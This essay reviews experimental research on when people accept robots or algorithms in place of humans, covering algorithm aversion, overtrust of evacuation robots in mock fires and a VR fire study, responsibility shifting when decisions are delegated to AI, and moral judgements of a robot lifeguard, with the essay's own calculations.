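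The taxi experiments did fix the level of safety. When the self-driving taxi was as safe as a human driver, fear and dread accounted for about 1.2 points of the 1.5-point drop in willingness, and lower trust accounted for most of the rest. When it was five times as safe, people trusted it about as much as a human driver. The gap in fear and dread also shrank, but people still felt more of both with the self-driving taxi (5.36 against 3.51 on the ten-point scale). A patient might likewise accept that a robot is safer than a stretcher team and still be frightened while it carries her.

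Newer surveys cover ordinary driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a poll of 1,164 US adults, 7% were very enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars and 18% were somewhat enthusiastic. Awan (2025), in *WSU study finds emotional responses are integral to people’s attitudes*, reports that emotions still matter to how people view the technology. Public enthusiasm therefore seems to have remained low, although attitudes to driverless cars are poor evidence of what someone having a heart attack would accept.

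### Disliking machines and wanting control

People who do a task themselves instead of delegating it to a robot may dislike delegating to a machine, or may dislike delegating at all. Both options offered to the German students involved delegating the task, so a wish to do it themselves cannot explain why 39% of them chose the experts.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, studied the wish for control more directly. They showed 50 people pairs of shapes and asked them to pick the better one. A right answer won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time whatever strategy they used. After 120 rounds, they could keep choosing or leave each choice to an algorithm, whose success rate and fee they saw and which changed each round. When a right answer won £10, an algorithm that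 was right 80% of the time and charged nothing was worth £8 on average, while choosing for oneself was worth £5.

The algorithm was the better choice in half of the rounds, so someone who wanted only to maximise their money would have delegated 50% of the time. Participants delegated 28.6% of the time when they could win money and 29.3% when they could lose it. They delegated more often when the algorithm was worth more, but most of their mistakes were failures to delegate. They kept the choice almost half of the time when delegating paid better, but delegated only about 5% of the time when it paid worse.

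Overconfidence explains a small part of this. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time instead of 50%. In the winning rounds, they were on average equally likely to delegate or not when the algorithm was worth £8.15. After allowing for each person's estimate of their own ability, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people gave up £2.50 per choice to stay in control. Each percentage point of accuracy was worth 10 pence, so if participants treated fees and accuracy alike, they required the algorithm to be about 25 points more accurate than they believed they were. In the losing rounds they gave up £3.53, or about 35 points, although the researchers did not detect a difference between winning and losing rounds. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests that they knew they were giving up money.

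These large margins don't show a dislike of machines, because no participant could delegate to a human. An earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, suggests that people are reluctant to give up control to humans too. Participants could bet that either they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about both, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time.

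Both motives may have influenced participants in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, the 2025 household-robot study. The 21 participants, aged 18 to 34, imagined four versions of the same robot. One was fully autonomous, one copied what its owner had taught it, a hired professional steered one remotely, and the owner steered the last. For two tasks where a mistake could harm someone's health, making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, participants overwhelmingly ranked the version they steered themselves first. They ranked the fully autonomous version last.

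Participants felt no more in control when a professional they did not know steered the robot than when it was autonomous, but for the health tasks they still ranked the autonomous robot lower. If control were all that mattered, the two should have ranked about equally, so something else counted against the autonomous robot. Participants may have disliked machines deciding about health, or believed the robot would make more mistakes. The study stated no success rates, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its sample is very small.

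People seem to want humans in charge of many other tasks too. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed people about 100 tasks and found that they showed little preference for full AI control and strongly preferred having a human lead and the machine help. Of the four factors in the study (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), trust was the most closely related to how much people would delegate.

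The difference between the two motives matters for the design of rescue robots. A commander who wants control might accept the robot if she could redirect it or call it back halfway up the stairs. This is plausible because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A commander who dislikes leaving a life to a machine would still send the crew, even if she could do this. Sending a crew does not normally reveal which motive a commander has, because the crew is human and she can also direct it by radio.

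### How far this carries over to a rescue

Most of the German students chose the better algorithm, as did about half of those who faced a grave scenario. In the British study of health-service centres, the preference switched to the computer program when it was only slightly above parity. This evidence supports the claim that a large minority will refuse a machine that clearly outperforms humans, and that this minority grows when the decision seems grave. It doesn't support the broader claim that people in general want a robot to be far better. An average can hide this split. If half of all commanders would accept a robot at parity and the other half would require a margin of +20, the average required margin would be +10, even though no commander would have set that requirement.

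None of these tasks is a robot rescue. The most important difference may be that sending humans into a fire also endangers the rescuers, while a doctor evaluating a scan or a person choosing between two shapes is in no danger. People who require a scan-reading program to outperform a doctor might drop that requirement for a robot if the alternative is sending two firefighters up a burning staircase. They might instead become stricter, because a rescue is as grave as any of the scenarios and the person who sends the robot may have to answer for a death. The participants were also not miners or firefighters, who may have their own reliability standards.

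Refusing a robot with better figures can also be sensible if one doubts the figures. Suppose the manufacturer states that its robot saves 90 victims in 100, and the commander thinks there is a probability c that this comes from tidy trials and that the rate in real fires is 60. The rate she should expect is then

0.90(1 − c) + 0.60c = 0.90 − 0.30c

The robot needs 0.74 to match the crew's expected deaths, so sending the crew is better if c is above 0.53. If the crew faced no danger, the robot would need 0.80, and sending the crew would be better if c were above one third. In either case, an observer who accepted the manufacturer's figure would call her algorithm-averse.

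The students had no reason to doubt their chances of a bonus in this way, because they could count the winning cards. But those who imagined themselves in the role may have responded as they would to a real company claiming that its cars succeed 70% of the time. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the rates they gave may not have matched what students expected of each technology.

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing overall statistical harm is only the starting point for judging a self-driving car safe enough. One possible reason is that errors can cluster. Human crews make different mistakes on different nights, whereas a fault in shared software could stop every robot in a city during the same earthquake. A fire service could reasonably pay something to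 avoid occasional failures everywhere at once, even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

Evidence should affect doubt about a robot's performance differently from aversion to using it. If a commander refuses the robot because she distrusts the manufacturer's trials, a long record of rescues in similar buildings should change her mind, though perhaps slowly. If she believes the record and still sends the crew, she requires the robot to be clearly better than the crew.

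## The view that people in an emergency follow even a robot that has failed

Experiments with staged emergencies suggest that many people who find a hallway full of smoke follow a robot even after watching it fail. They have little time and no success rates to compare, whereas the German students could count the winning cards before choosing between the algorithm and the experts, and had no time pressure. If people in an emergency would follow a robot whatever its record, the required margins that people state in calm surveys would be a poor guide to how they act in danger.

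Researchers call this behaviour overtrust. Xu, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quotes a definition in which one form of overtrust is accepting a risk because one believes the robot can do something it cannot. Someone who follows a robot that has failed out of politeness relies on it too much, but without that belief. It therefore matters why people follow the robot, as well as how many do.

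### The 2016 mock fire

The best-known experiment is by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the research was about. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led the volunteers to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

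Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit by red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

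Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. These totals combine a main experiment with several small follow-ups. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had earlier guided half of them badly. In one follow-up, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo Australia, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. The other ten participants presumably include those who heard that the robot had broken down.

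| Part of the study | People | Followed | Waited | Took the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other follow-ups (by subtraction) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The main experiment is therefore the only one that fits Robinette's statement, in the institute's announcement, that all of the volunteers followed the robot however well it had performed before. The result is still striking, because the research team had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost. The institute also notes that people sometimes pass nearby emergency exits to leave by a more familiar entrance. In the mock fire, the familiar entrance also had the exit signs, but people followed the robot away from it.

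But the experiment cannot show that the robot's record made no difference. Only 13 people in the main experiment saw the robot perform badly. If 80% of all such people would follow it, everyone in a group of 13 would still do so about 5% of the time. And because everyone in both halves followed the robot, the experiment could not detect a loss of trust too small to change a decision. Suppose a volunteer starts out 90% sure that an emergency robot will point the right way, and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had seen nine attempts. By the formula for Bayes' rule given earlier, one failure lowers her estimate to 81% and a second to about 74%. If she thinks she has a 70% chance of getting out safely through the smoke without the robot, she follows it in all three cases.

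She might also have avoided the smoky hallway without a robot. All 42 volunteers had a robot in front of them, so we can't tell how many would have looked for another way out on their own. The robot sent most of them to another exit, which is much less harmful than sending them into a fire.

A larger test in a real building suggests that most people follow a robot by default. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off an unexpected smoke alarm, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. Of 112 people, some alone and some in groups, 95.28% reportedly followed. That percentage fits 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably left six people out of the calculation. The summary of the study mentions no earlier mistakes by the robot. The robot that had wandered around before the mock fire was therefore followed about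 as often as one without a known bad record, though the buildings and procedures differed.

### The 2026 virtual-reality study

Researchers can fill a real hallway with artificial smoke, but they can hardly surround students with flames or stage a shooting around them except in virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method, which teams at Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Merced, developed together. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues later added that virtual reality lets them measure behaviour that a count of followers would miss, such as how far people stay from the robot and how they look for information. UC Merced's *How I AI* explains that the laboratory builds its scenes with video-game software and compares a humanoid robot called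 Ameca with machines shaped like dogs or tanks.

Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis led the laboratory's 2026 study, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Press accounts describe a harder test than the mock fire. *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) reports that participants moved through a virtual copy of a real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck released the smell of smoke and a heater supplied warmth. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass that the researchers had recorded.

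A robot guided participants around a building, took two wrong turns and admitted both mistakes. When the emergency began, the robot announced it, told participants to follow, and headed past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. Fifty-nine per cent of participants followed it.

*За роботом хоть в огонь*, in Подмосковье сегодня, reports that the study had 298 participants, all students, and that 59% of those who received dangerous instructions followed them. Not all 298 may have received such instructions, so the number who followed them may not be 59% of 298. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* gives a similar share, nearly three in five, but this is not independent confirmation because all the reports describe the same experiment.

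Participants followed a humanoid robot more often than a less humanlike one. The rate was 69% for the humanoid. For the less humanlike robot, 홍 gives 49% and the Russian report gives 46–49%, adding that the humanoid also gestured a lot. The figures are consistent if about half of the participants had the humanoid, since the average of 69% and 49% is 59%. The difference may not come from body shape alone, because the two kinds of robot also seem to have moved differently.

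When the robot lost power and stopped giving guidance, every participant fled to safety or hid. People could therefore find a safe place by themselves, so following the robot left them worse off. This comparison is the study's main advantage over the 2016 mock fire, because it makes calling the behaviour overtrust much easier to justify. In the mock fire, the robot might have been right about the back exit.

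It is less clear how much the two wrong turns reduced following, because neither report mentions a group whose robot made no mistakes. If 60% would have followed a faultless robot, the mistakes hardly mattered, but if 90% would have, the mistakes deterred about a third of potential followers. Even this experiment does not fully support the claim that people in danger rely on a robot whatever its record, since 41% did not follow it.

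The two studies suggest that people give more weight to a robot's current instruction than to its past performance. All 26 people in the main mock fire accepted directions to a back exit. Fewer accepted directions towards flames or gunfire, and only two of six entered the blocked room. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that participants in the mock fire questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. The comparison is loose because the dangers and the numbers of people differed so much, but a focus on the current instruction would explain why earlier mistakes had so little visible effect.

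The Merced laboratory has also found people deferring to bad advice when they didn't have to walk anywhere. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. In another of the laboratory's studies, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

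### Why people follow

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), Wagner, Robinette and Howard, who had all worked on the mock fire, warn that an observer may see trust where a person following a robot simply saw no other option. This explanation partly fits the mock fire, where volunteers knew the way they had come in, but it was full of smoke. It fits the virtual reality results less well, since everyone found a safe place once the robot was off. A weaker form of it could still hold if the robot drew attention away from the exit. The Merced researchers similarly argue that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider.

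Participants might also have felt safe because they were in an experiment. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Robinette and colleagues considered this possibility. They also considered that students might trust technology more than other people do, or might have followed the robot to be polite. The behaviour of participants whose robot had lost power suggests that they took the scene seriously, but it doesn't prove that they felt in danger. A student who treats the fire as a game will also head for the exit when alone, and may follow a robot that says "follow me" because the game seems to require it. This objection applies less to the 2023 alarm test, whose participants did not expect an emergency, but its robot led them to a real exit. For ethical reasons, no study combines an alarm that people believe with a plainly dangerous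 instruction.

People may have followed the robot because it seemed to have authority. It carried an official-looking label, and the experimenters had asked volunteers to follow it before the fire began. A commenter on Schneier (2016), *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, suggested that it was standing in for the person who gave that first instruction. If so, far fewer people should have followed it after an experimenter said it had broken down, because the experimenter was then withdrawing support for it. Nine of the ten people in those follow-ups still went where it pointed, although ten are too few to rule out a moderate drop. Unless a humanlike body adds authority of its own, authority also doesn't explain the humanoid's 20-point lead in virtual reality, because both kinds of robot had the same job and gave the same order.

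Wagner's explanation in 2016 was that people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". That belief is reasonable in a modern building, where a robot could be connected to every smoke detector. A wrong turn on the way to a conference room is weak evidence of whether it knows where the fire is. Another commenter on Schneier's post made the related objection that guiding visitors to a meeting was not the job written on the robot's side. The blocked room supports Wagner's explanation, because most people stopped deferring to the robot when they could see that its instruction made no sense. The virtual-reality study counts against it, because people walked towards flames in front of them, and following the robot was related more to how much they liked it than to how intelligent they thought it was.

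Georgia Tech's researchers proposed that time pressure, which separates an emergency from an ordinary mistake, made the robot's authority more persuasive. But time pressure cannot be enough on its own. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) found that many people in online mazes with a time limit abandoned a robot that had guided them poorly. Time pressure also doesn't seem to be necessary. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* cites an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the rubbish because a robot in the room told them to, even though there was no emergency. They were unwilling to do it when the robot gave the instruction over a video link. To measure the effect of time pressure, an experimenter would have to give some participants ten seconds and others two minutes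 in the same fire.

The correlation with liking points to a social explanation, which the Merced researchers favour. They argue that people under stress want to stay close to others, and that this instinct becomes dangerous when they mistake an error-prone machine for a well-meaning companion. This accounts for both the correlation and the humanoid's advantage. However, students who were already inclined to go along with the robot might have rated it more kindly. To show that liking causes following, an experimenter would need to make the same robot more or less likeable.

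Outside emergencies, a sociable manner can make a robot lose more influence when it fails. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that in a study with Pepper, another humanoid, mistakes did the most harm to the more engaging version. According to Srugim's *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, fifty adults each spent about two and a half hours with either a Pepper that nodded and made eye contact or one that hardly moved. After two sessions without errors, the robot began to interrupt and give irrelevant answers, and the expressive version's influence on participants' decisions fell by more than half. Danger may reverse the effect, or people may forgive two wrong turns more easily than rude conversation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

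Earlier evidence suggests that the Merced robot's admissions of error would have done little to win back people's trust. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) tested apologies and promises in a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. An apology helped when the robot gave it while asking people to trust it again, but not when it apologised straight after the mistake. The Merced robot admitted its mistakes during the tour and, as far as the press reports describe, did not apologise again when it later announced the emergency.

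The belief that robots know more best explains the results from the mock fire and the blocked room, and the social explanation fits the virtual-reality results, but no single explanation fits every condition. Both could be true because the robots differed. The first had two pointing arms and a sign, while the second could walk a frightened student through a building and talk to them on the way.

### Following is not choosing a robot over a human

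The people in these experiments complied with a robot, like the warehouse worker who crawls where it tells him to. They could stop when something looked wrong, as two people did when they turned round and left the blocked room. A worker whom the robot carries cannot do this. People who would walk behind a robot might refuse to let it lift them, although someone who has passed out could not refuse.

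Wagner, Robinette and Howard draw a related distinction between evacuees and operators. An operator who doubts a robot can take over the controls, while an evacuee faces the danger in person and has only their own intuition to weigh against the robot's instruction. An incident commander stands outside the building, knows both success rates and has a crew ready, so the mock fire is weak evidence of whether she would send a robot that had failed last week.

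The experiments also don't show how the robot compares with a human guide. The Christian Science Monitor assumed in its headline that people trust robot rescuers more than humans, but no volunteer in the mock fire had a human guide, and the press accounts of the virtual-reality study don't mention one either. If 80% of students would follow a security guard who had also got lost twice, the robot's 59% would show that people judge its mistakes more harshly than a human's. If only 40% would follow the guard, people would be more willing to follow the robot. Schneier asked in 2016 where the robot ranks among human authority figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student, and these experiments don't answer his question.

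Studies with crowds come a little closer to comparing robots with humans, because participants can see other people going a different way. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, suggested that evacuees may be more likely to follow other humans than a robot. In simulations reported in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that more people followed the robot against a crowd of animated characters when it explained its directions. So a robot that almost everyone follows when it is the only guide may lose many followers once humans offer an alternative. These results don't show how much better than humans a robot must perform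 before people choose it, because a crowd has no success rate to compare with the robot's and people may follow it for company.

The experiments do permit another comparison, between the robot and the evacuees themselves. Let s be the share of people who would reach safety on their own, r the share who would reach it if everyone followed the robot, and f the share who actually follow. If followers and the rest are otherwise alike, the share who reach safety is

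fr + (1 − f)s = s + f(r − s)

In the virtual building, people who found their own way all reached safety (s = 1), the robot led its followers into danger (r = 0), and 59% followed it, so 41% reached safety. In a smoke-filled tower where only 70% would find their own way out, a robot that leads 90% of its followers to safety would save about 12 more people in 100 at the same rate of following. With a robot that succeeds half the time, about 12 fewer would get out. The gain or loss depends on how well the robot performs relative to the evacuees, and it grows as more people follow. Whoever installs a guide robot therefore has to establish beforehand that r exceeds s, because many of the people inside will not check.

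## The view that responsibility and moral choice matter more than performance

On this view, people deciding whether to send a robot care less about how often it succeeds than about who is responsible for a death and whether a machine should choose whom to save. If the robot and the crew both save 80 victims in 100, someone who cares only about the victims' chances has no reason to prefer either, so any preference must come from something else. In the warehouse, that could be the danger to the two firefighters, which gives the robot an advantage of 6 points. A test of this view therefore needs both equal performance and a task in which nobody gets hurt.

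The studies of health-service centres and taxis both included a condition in which performance was equal, and participants in both leaned towards the humans. But the participants only rated services, and none had to decide for someone else and face that person's reaction.

### The same record for human and machine

The experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* came closer. In 2019, 149 people at a German university had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The computer drew one puzzle, and if the answer that counted was right, another participant received extra money. The delegate was a fellow participant for 76 people and an algorithm for 73. Everyone saw a chart of how often their type of delegate made mistakes. The algorithm's record matched that of the people in the room, so the main difference between the groups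 was whether the delegate was human.

In the human group 46.1% delegated, and in the machine group 56.2% did. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but this doesn't prove people were indifferent. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in the human's favour to 26 points in the machine's.

Participants' opinion of their own performance had a much clearer effect. Each extra mistake they thought they had made raised the odds of delegating by about 50%, as one would expect if people delegate based on performance.

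Each participant also judged the person who had decided for them, and could raise or lower that person's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which had occurred.

| Available delegate | Outcome | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Machine | Good | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Human | Bad | €0.73 | €0.83 |
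| Machine | Bad | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Even a bad outcome earned a reward on average, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. People who delegated to a machine that failed received 44 cents more than people in the same group who failed by themselves (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human who failed brought no detectable benefit. The researchers concluded that machines may help people evade punishment.

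That conclusion needs some caution, because each comparison is between delegating and doing the task oneself. The direct comparison is between €1.30 for a failed machine and €0.83 for a failed human. That gap is only about 1.2 standard errors because the answers varied so widely, and chance could easily produce it.

A commander whose robot let someone die might not get the same leniency as a student whose algorithm lost a stranger a few euros. The researchers mention Elish's fear that humans who work with machines will be blamed for accidents beyond their control. They also describe how, after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Arizona residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

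### Handing a moral decision to an AI

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied a decision that, unlike a logic puzzle, has no right answer. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants. Participants could let a $5 donation go ahead, which would buy one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation, which would give seven children vitamin A. Both charities protect young children from conditions that can kill them. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, but they would then never learn which donation went ahead. Some could delegate only to another participant, and others only to an AI. Where the decision was real, the researchers carried it out for one participant in ten.

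| Experiment | Delegated to a human | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First (800 people, mostly students) | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second (German and US samples) | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Second, real donations only | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second, imagined donations only | 20.7% | 25.9% |

People delegated more often when the delegate was an AI, although most kept the decision in every condition. Asking some participants in the first experiment which of two donation vouchers to destroy made no detectable difference to how often they delegated. In the second experiment, the preference for AI did not differ detectably by country, age or gender.

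The overall gap was about 10 points in each experiment, almost the same as in the puzzle experiment. The gap in the puzzle experiment may therefore reflect a real preference that a sample of 149 people was too small to detect, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

Participants knew nothing about the quality of either delegate, so those who chose the AI may have done so because they expected it to decide better. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people like the human delegate, but participants didn't know this. The experiments therefore don't hold expected performance equal between the two delegates.

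### Shifting responsibility and changing one's mind about the AI

Hüholt and Szech explain the preference partly by responsibility shifting, handing over a decision to feel or appear less responsible for the outcome. Earlier experiments had found this with human delegates. If it also applies to AI, people should delegate to an AI more often when the decision has consequences, because only then is there responsibility to shift. Delegation to AI rose from 25.9% for imagined donations to 29.7% for real ones, while delegation to humans fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people facing a real choice feel that if a human has to make it, they should make it themselves.

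People who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may have made people feel less responsible, or people who felt less responsible may have been readier to delegate. Delegation was also more common among people who found the choice hard. In the second experiment, 16.8% of those who found the choice very easy delegated, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult, so people probably didn't delegate out of indifference to the children.

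Hüholt and Szech also infer that people raised their opinion of the AI when they needed an excuse to use it. After deciding, participants rated how well an AI can make such decisions. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Among those who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, and a real donation doesn't make an AI any more capable.

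The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit this. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would decide better and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a human, only one expected a better decision, and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. People can hardly claim that a random stranger has better moral judgement than they do, but they can claim it of an AI they know nothing about.

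The shift in belief is small, however, at 0.18 points. It could also have occurred because people with a real decision to make thought harder about what an AI could do and came away slightly more impressed. A better test would pay participants for accurately estimating the AI's performance, so that overestimating it would reduce their pay.

If the self-serving explanation is right, publishing success rates should weaken the effect. A commander can tell herself that a new robot is better than her crew when it has been to only three fires, but this is harder when she knows that robot and crew both save 80 victims in 100.

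### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Hüholt and Szech's result seems to contradict a good deal of research. In 2018 Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People thought machines cannot fully think and feel. The same year, Gogoll and Uhl reported that people were strongly averse to giving an algorithm a task that affected someone else's pay, and that observers rewarded a person less for delegating to a machine than to a human.

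The difference may depend partly on whether people have to make the decision themselves. People who are only asked whether a machine should make a moral decision gain nothing by saying yes, while those who have to make it can escape it by delegating. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider of a fictional layoff decision, in which interviews suggested that people delegated to an AI mainly to be relieved of responsibility. Some of the people the layoffs would affect preferred a human to decide. Similarly, a commander could want to delegate a rescue decision to a robot while the worker on the upper floor wants a human to make it.

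The results also conflict less than they appear to. The average rating of the AI's moral ability stayed below the middle of the scale even when the donation was real, and about 70% of participants refused to delegate to it. Doubt about machines as moral judges was therefore still common. Participants in the donation experiments chose between deciding themselves and delegating to either an AI or a human stranger with no expertise, so no one chose between the AI and the human. They might have delegated far more often to a paramedic with 20 years of experience than to the AI.

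### Responsibility aversion

Responsibility could affect delegation even if people don't care whether the delegate is a machine. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) studied why people become more willing to hand over a decision when it affects others as well as themselves. Participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and had to pick the one with more dots. In some rounds, a right answer earned money only for the participant. In others, it earned the same amount for each member of the participant's group of four, who had met and played games together beforehand.

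Participants were equally accurate in both kinds of round but slightly less confident when the group depended on them, by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Their confidence still dropped in a version where they could see from their results that they did equally well for the group. Quadrupling the stakes for the participant alone did not lower confidence, so money does not seem to be the cause.

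In another task, participants could leave the choice to a panel of experts who were right either 70% or 90% of the time. Bao and colleagues describe the decision with a simple model:

Δ = Q_d − Q_l + φ_d

Q_d is how likely the person thinks the delegate is to be right, and Q_l is how likely they think they are to be right themselves. φ_d is their preference for delegating as such, which is positive if they like to hand decisions over and negative if they like to keep them. The person delegates if Δ is above zero.

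Suppose the warehouse has two staircases, and the commander must decide which one her crew should climb. Software that picks the right staircase 90% of the time could decide for her. She is 76% sure of her own choice, and she dislikes giving up decisions enough that φ_d = −0.15. Then

Δ = 0.90 − 0.76 − 0.15 = −0.01

and she decides for herself. If the thought of the trapped worker lowers her confidence to 74%, Δ becomes +0.01 and she delegates. With software that is right only 70% of the time, Δ is −0.21 at first and −0.19 after her confidence falls, so she decides for herself either way.

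The experiment produced the same pattern. Responsibility for the group raised the odds of delegating to the 90% experts by roughly 13%, but had no detectable effect with the 70% experts. Bao and colleagues reproduced the increase by putting the measured drop in confidence into the model and leaving φ_d unchanged.

In this model, the required margin is −φ_d, or 15 points for the commander, if she judges both success rates correctly. If she is right 76% of the time but believes she is right only 74% of the time, she will switch to software that is right 89% of the time, which is only 13 points better than she is. Responsibility has made her slightly less demanding, the opposite of what one might expect, since a person who must answer for a death has reason to insist on a better robot.

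Most participants still preferred to keep control and earned less as a result. Their preference also depended on the delegate, since φ_d was more favourable to the 90% experts than to the 70% experts. So the margin a person requires may not be a fixed trait.

The experts in this study were human, and delegating to them let group members avoid responsibility more completely than usual. At the end, the experimenters told each group how accurate its members had been, but counted only the rounds in which members had decided for themselves. After a fatal fire, by contrast, investigators would ask the commander why she had relied on the software.

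### Choosing whom to save

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, asked people to judge a rescue in which the lifeguard has to leave someone behind. In their basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water and drift apart, and the lifeguard has time to reach either the fisherman or the pair. The lifeguard is a human in some versions and a robot in others.

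Earlier research mostly used the trolley dilemma, in which someone can kill one person to save several others or do nothing and let them die. In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people thought it was more wrong for a human to sacrifice the one person than to do nothing, while they thought it was more wrong for a robot to do nothing. But people may dislike a robot that does nothing simply because they expect a machine to do its job. The boating story avoids this problem because the lifeguard rescues someone in either case.

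The largest sample came from an online survey by Yleisradio, Finland's public broadcaster, with about 19,000 respondents. The survey asked only about a robot. Respondents rated each possible rescue from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (very acceptable), first for a scenario in which the motorboaters were drunk and then for one in which a motor failed through nobody's fault.

| Cause of the crash | Robot saves the fisherman | Robot saves the two motorboaters |
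|---|---|---|
| Drunk motorboaters | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Motor failure | 4.93 | 5.10 |

When the motorboaters were to blame, people strongly preferred that the robot save the one innocent man, even though two people would then die instead of one. This is the best evidence that a moral consideration can outweigh the number of lives saved. The respondents were self-selected visitors to the page, but the experiments, with 3,752 other participants, also found that innocence usually mattered more than the number of people saved. When everyone was equally guilty or equally innocent, participants preferred saving the two.

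People also want human lifeguards to save the innocent, so this preference alone doesn't explain any reluctance to use robots. It matters more whether the preference is stronger for robots than for humans. In the first experiment, with 216 Finnish speakers, participants approved of the robot about one point more (on a seven-point scale) for saving the fisherman than for saving the drunk pair. For the human, the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant.

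In two later experiments, Sundvall and colleagues varied how they described the robot. When a humanlike robot could think for itself and a floating drone only followed its program, people judged the humanlike robot more harshly than the human or the drone for saving the drunk pair. When the drone was the one that could think for itself, people also judged it more harshly than the human. A humanlike body and an apparently independent mind may therefore both raise the moral standard people apply.

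The researchers then varied who was drunk and had each participant judge both possible rescues by either a human or a humanlike robot. The worst decision was to save a single drunk fisherman and leave two innocent people to die. Participants rated it 0.69 points less acceptable from the robot than from the human in an English-speaking sample of 912, and 0.76 points less in a Czech sample of 811. For saving a drunk pair instead of an innocent fisherman, the gap was 0.40 points among the Czechs, with no detectable gap among the English speakers.

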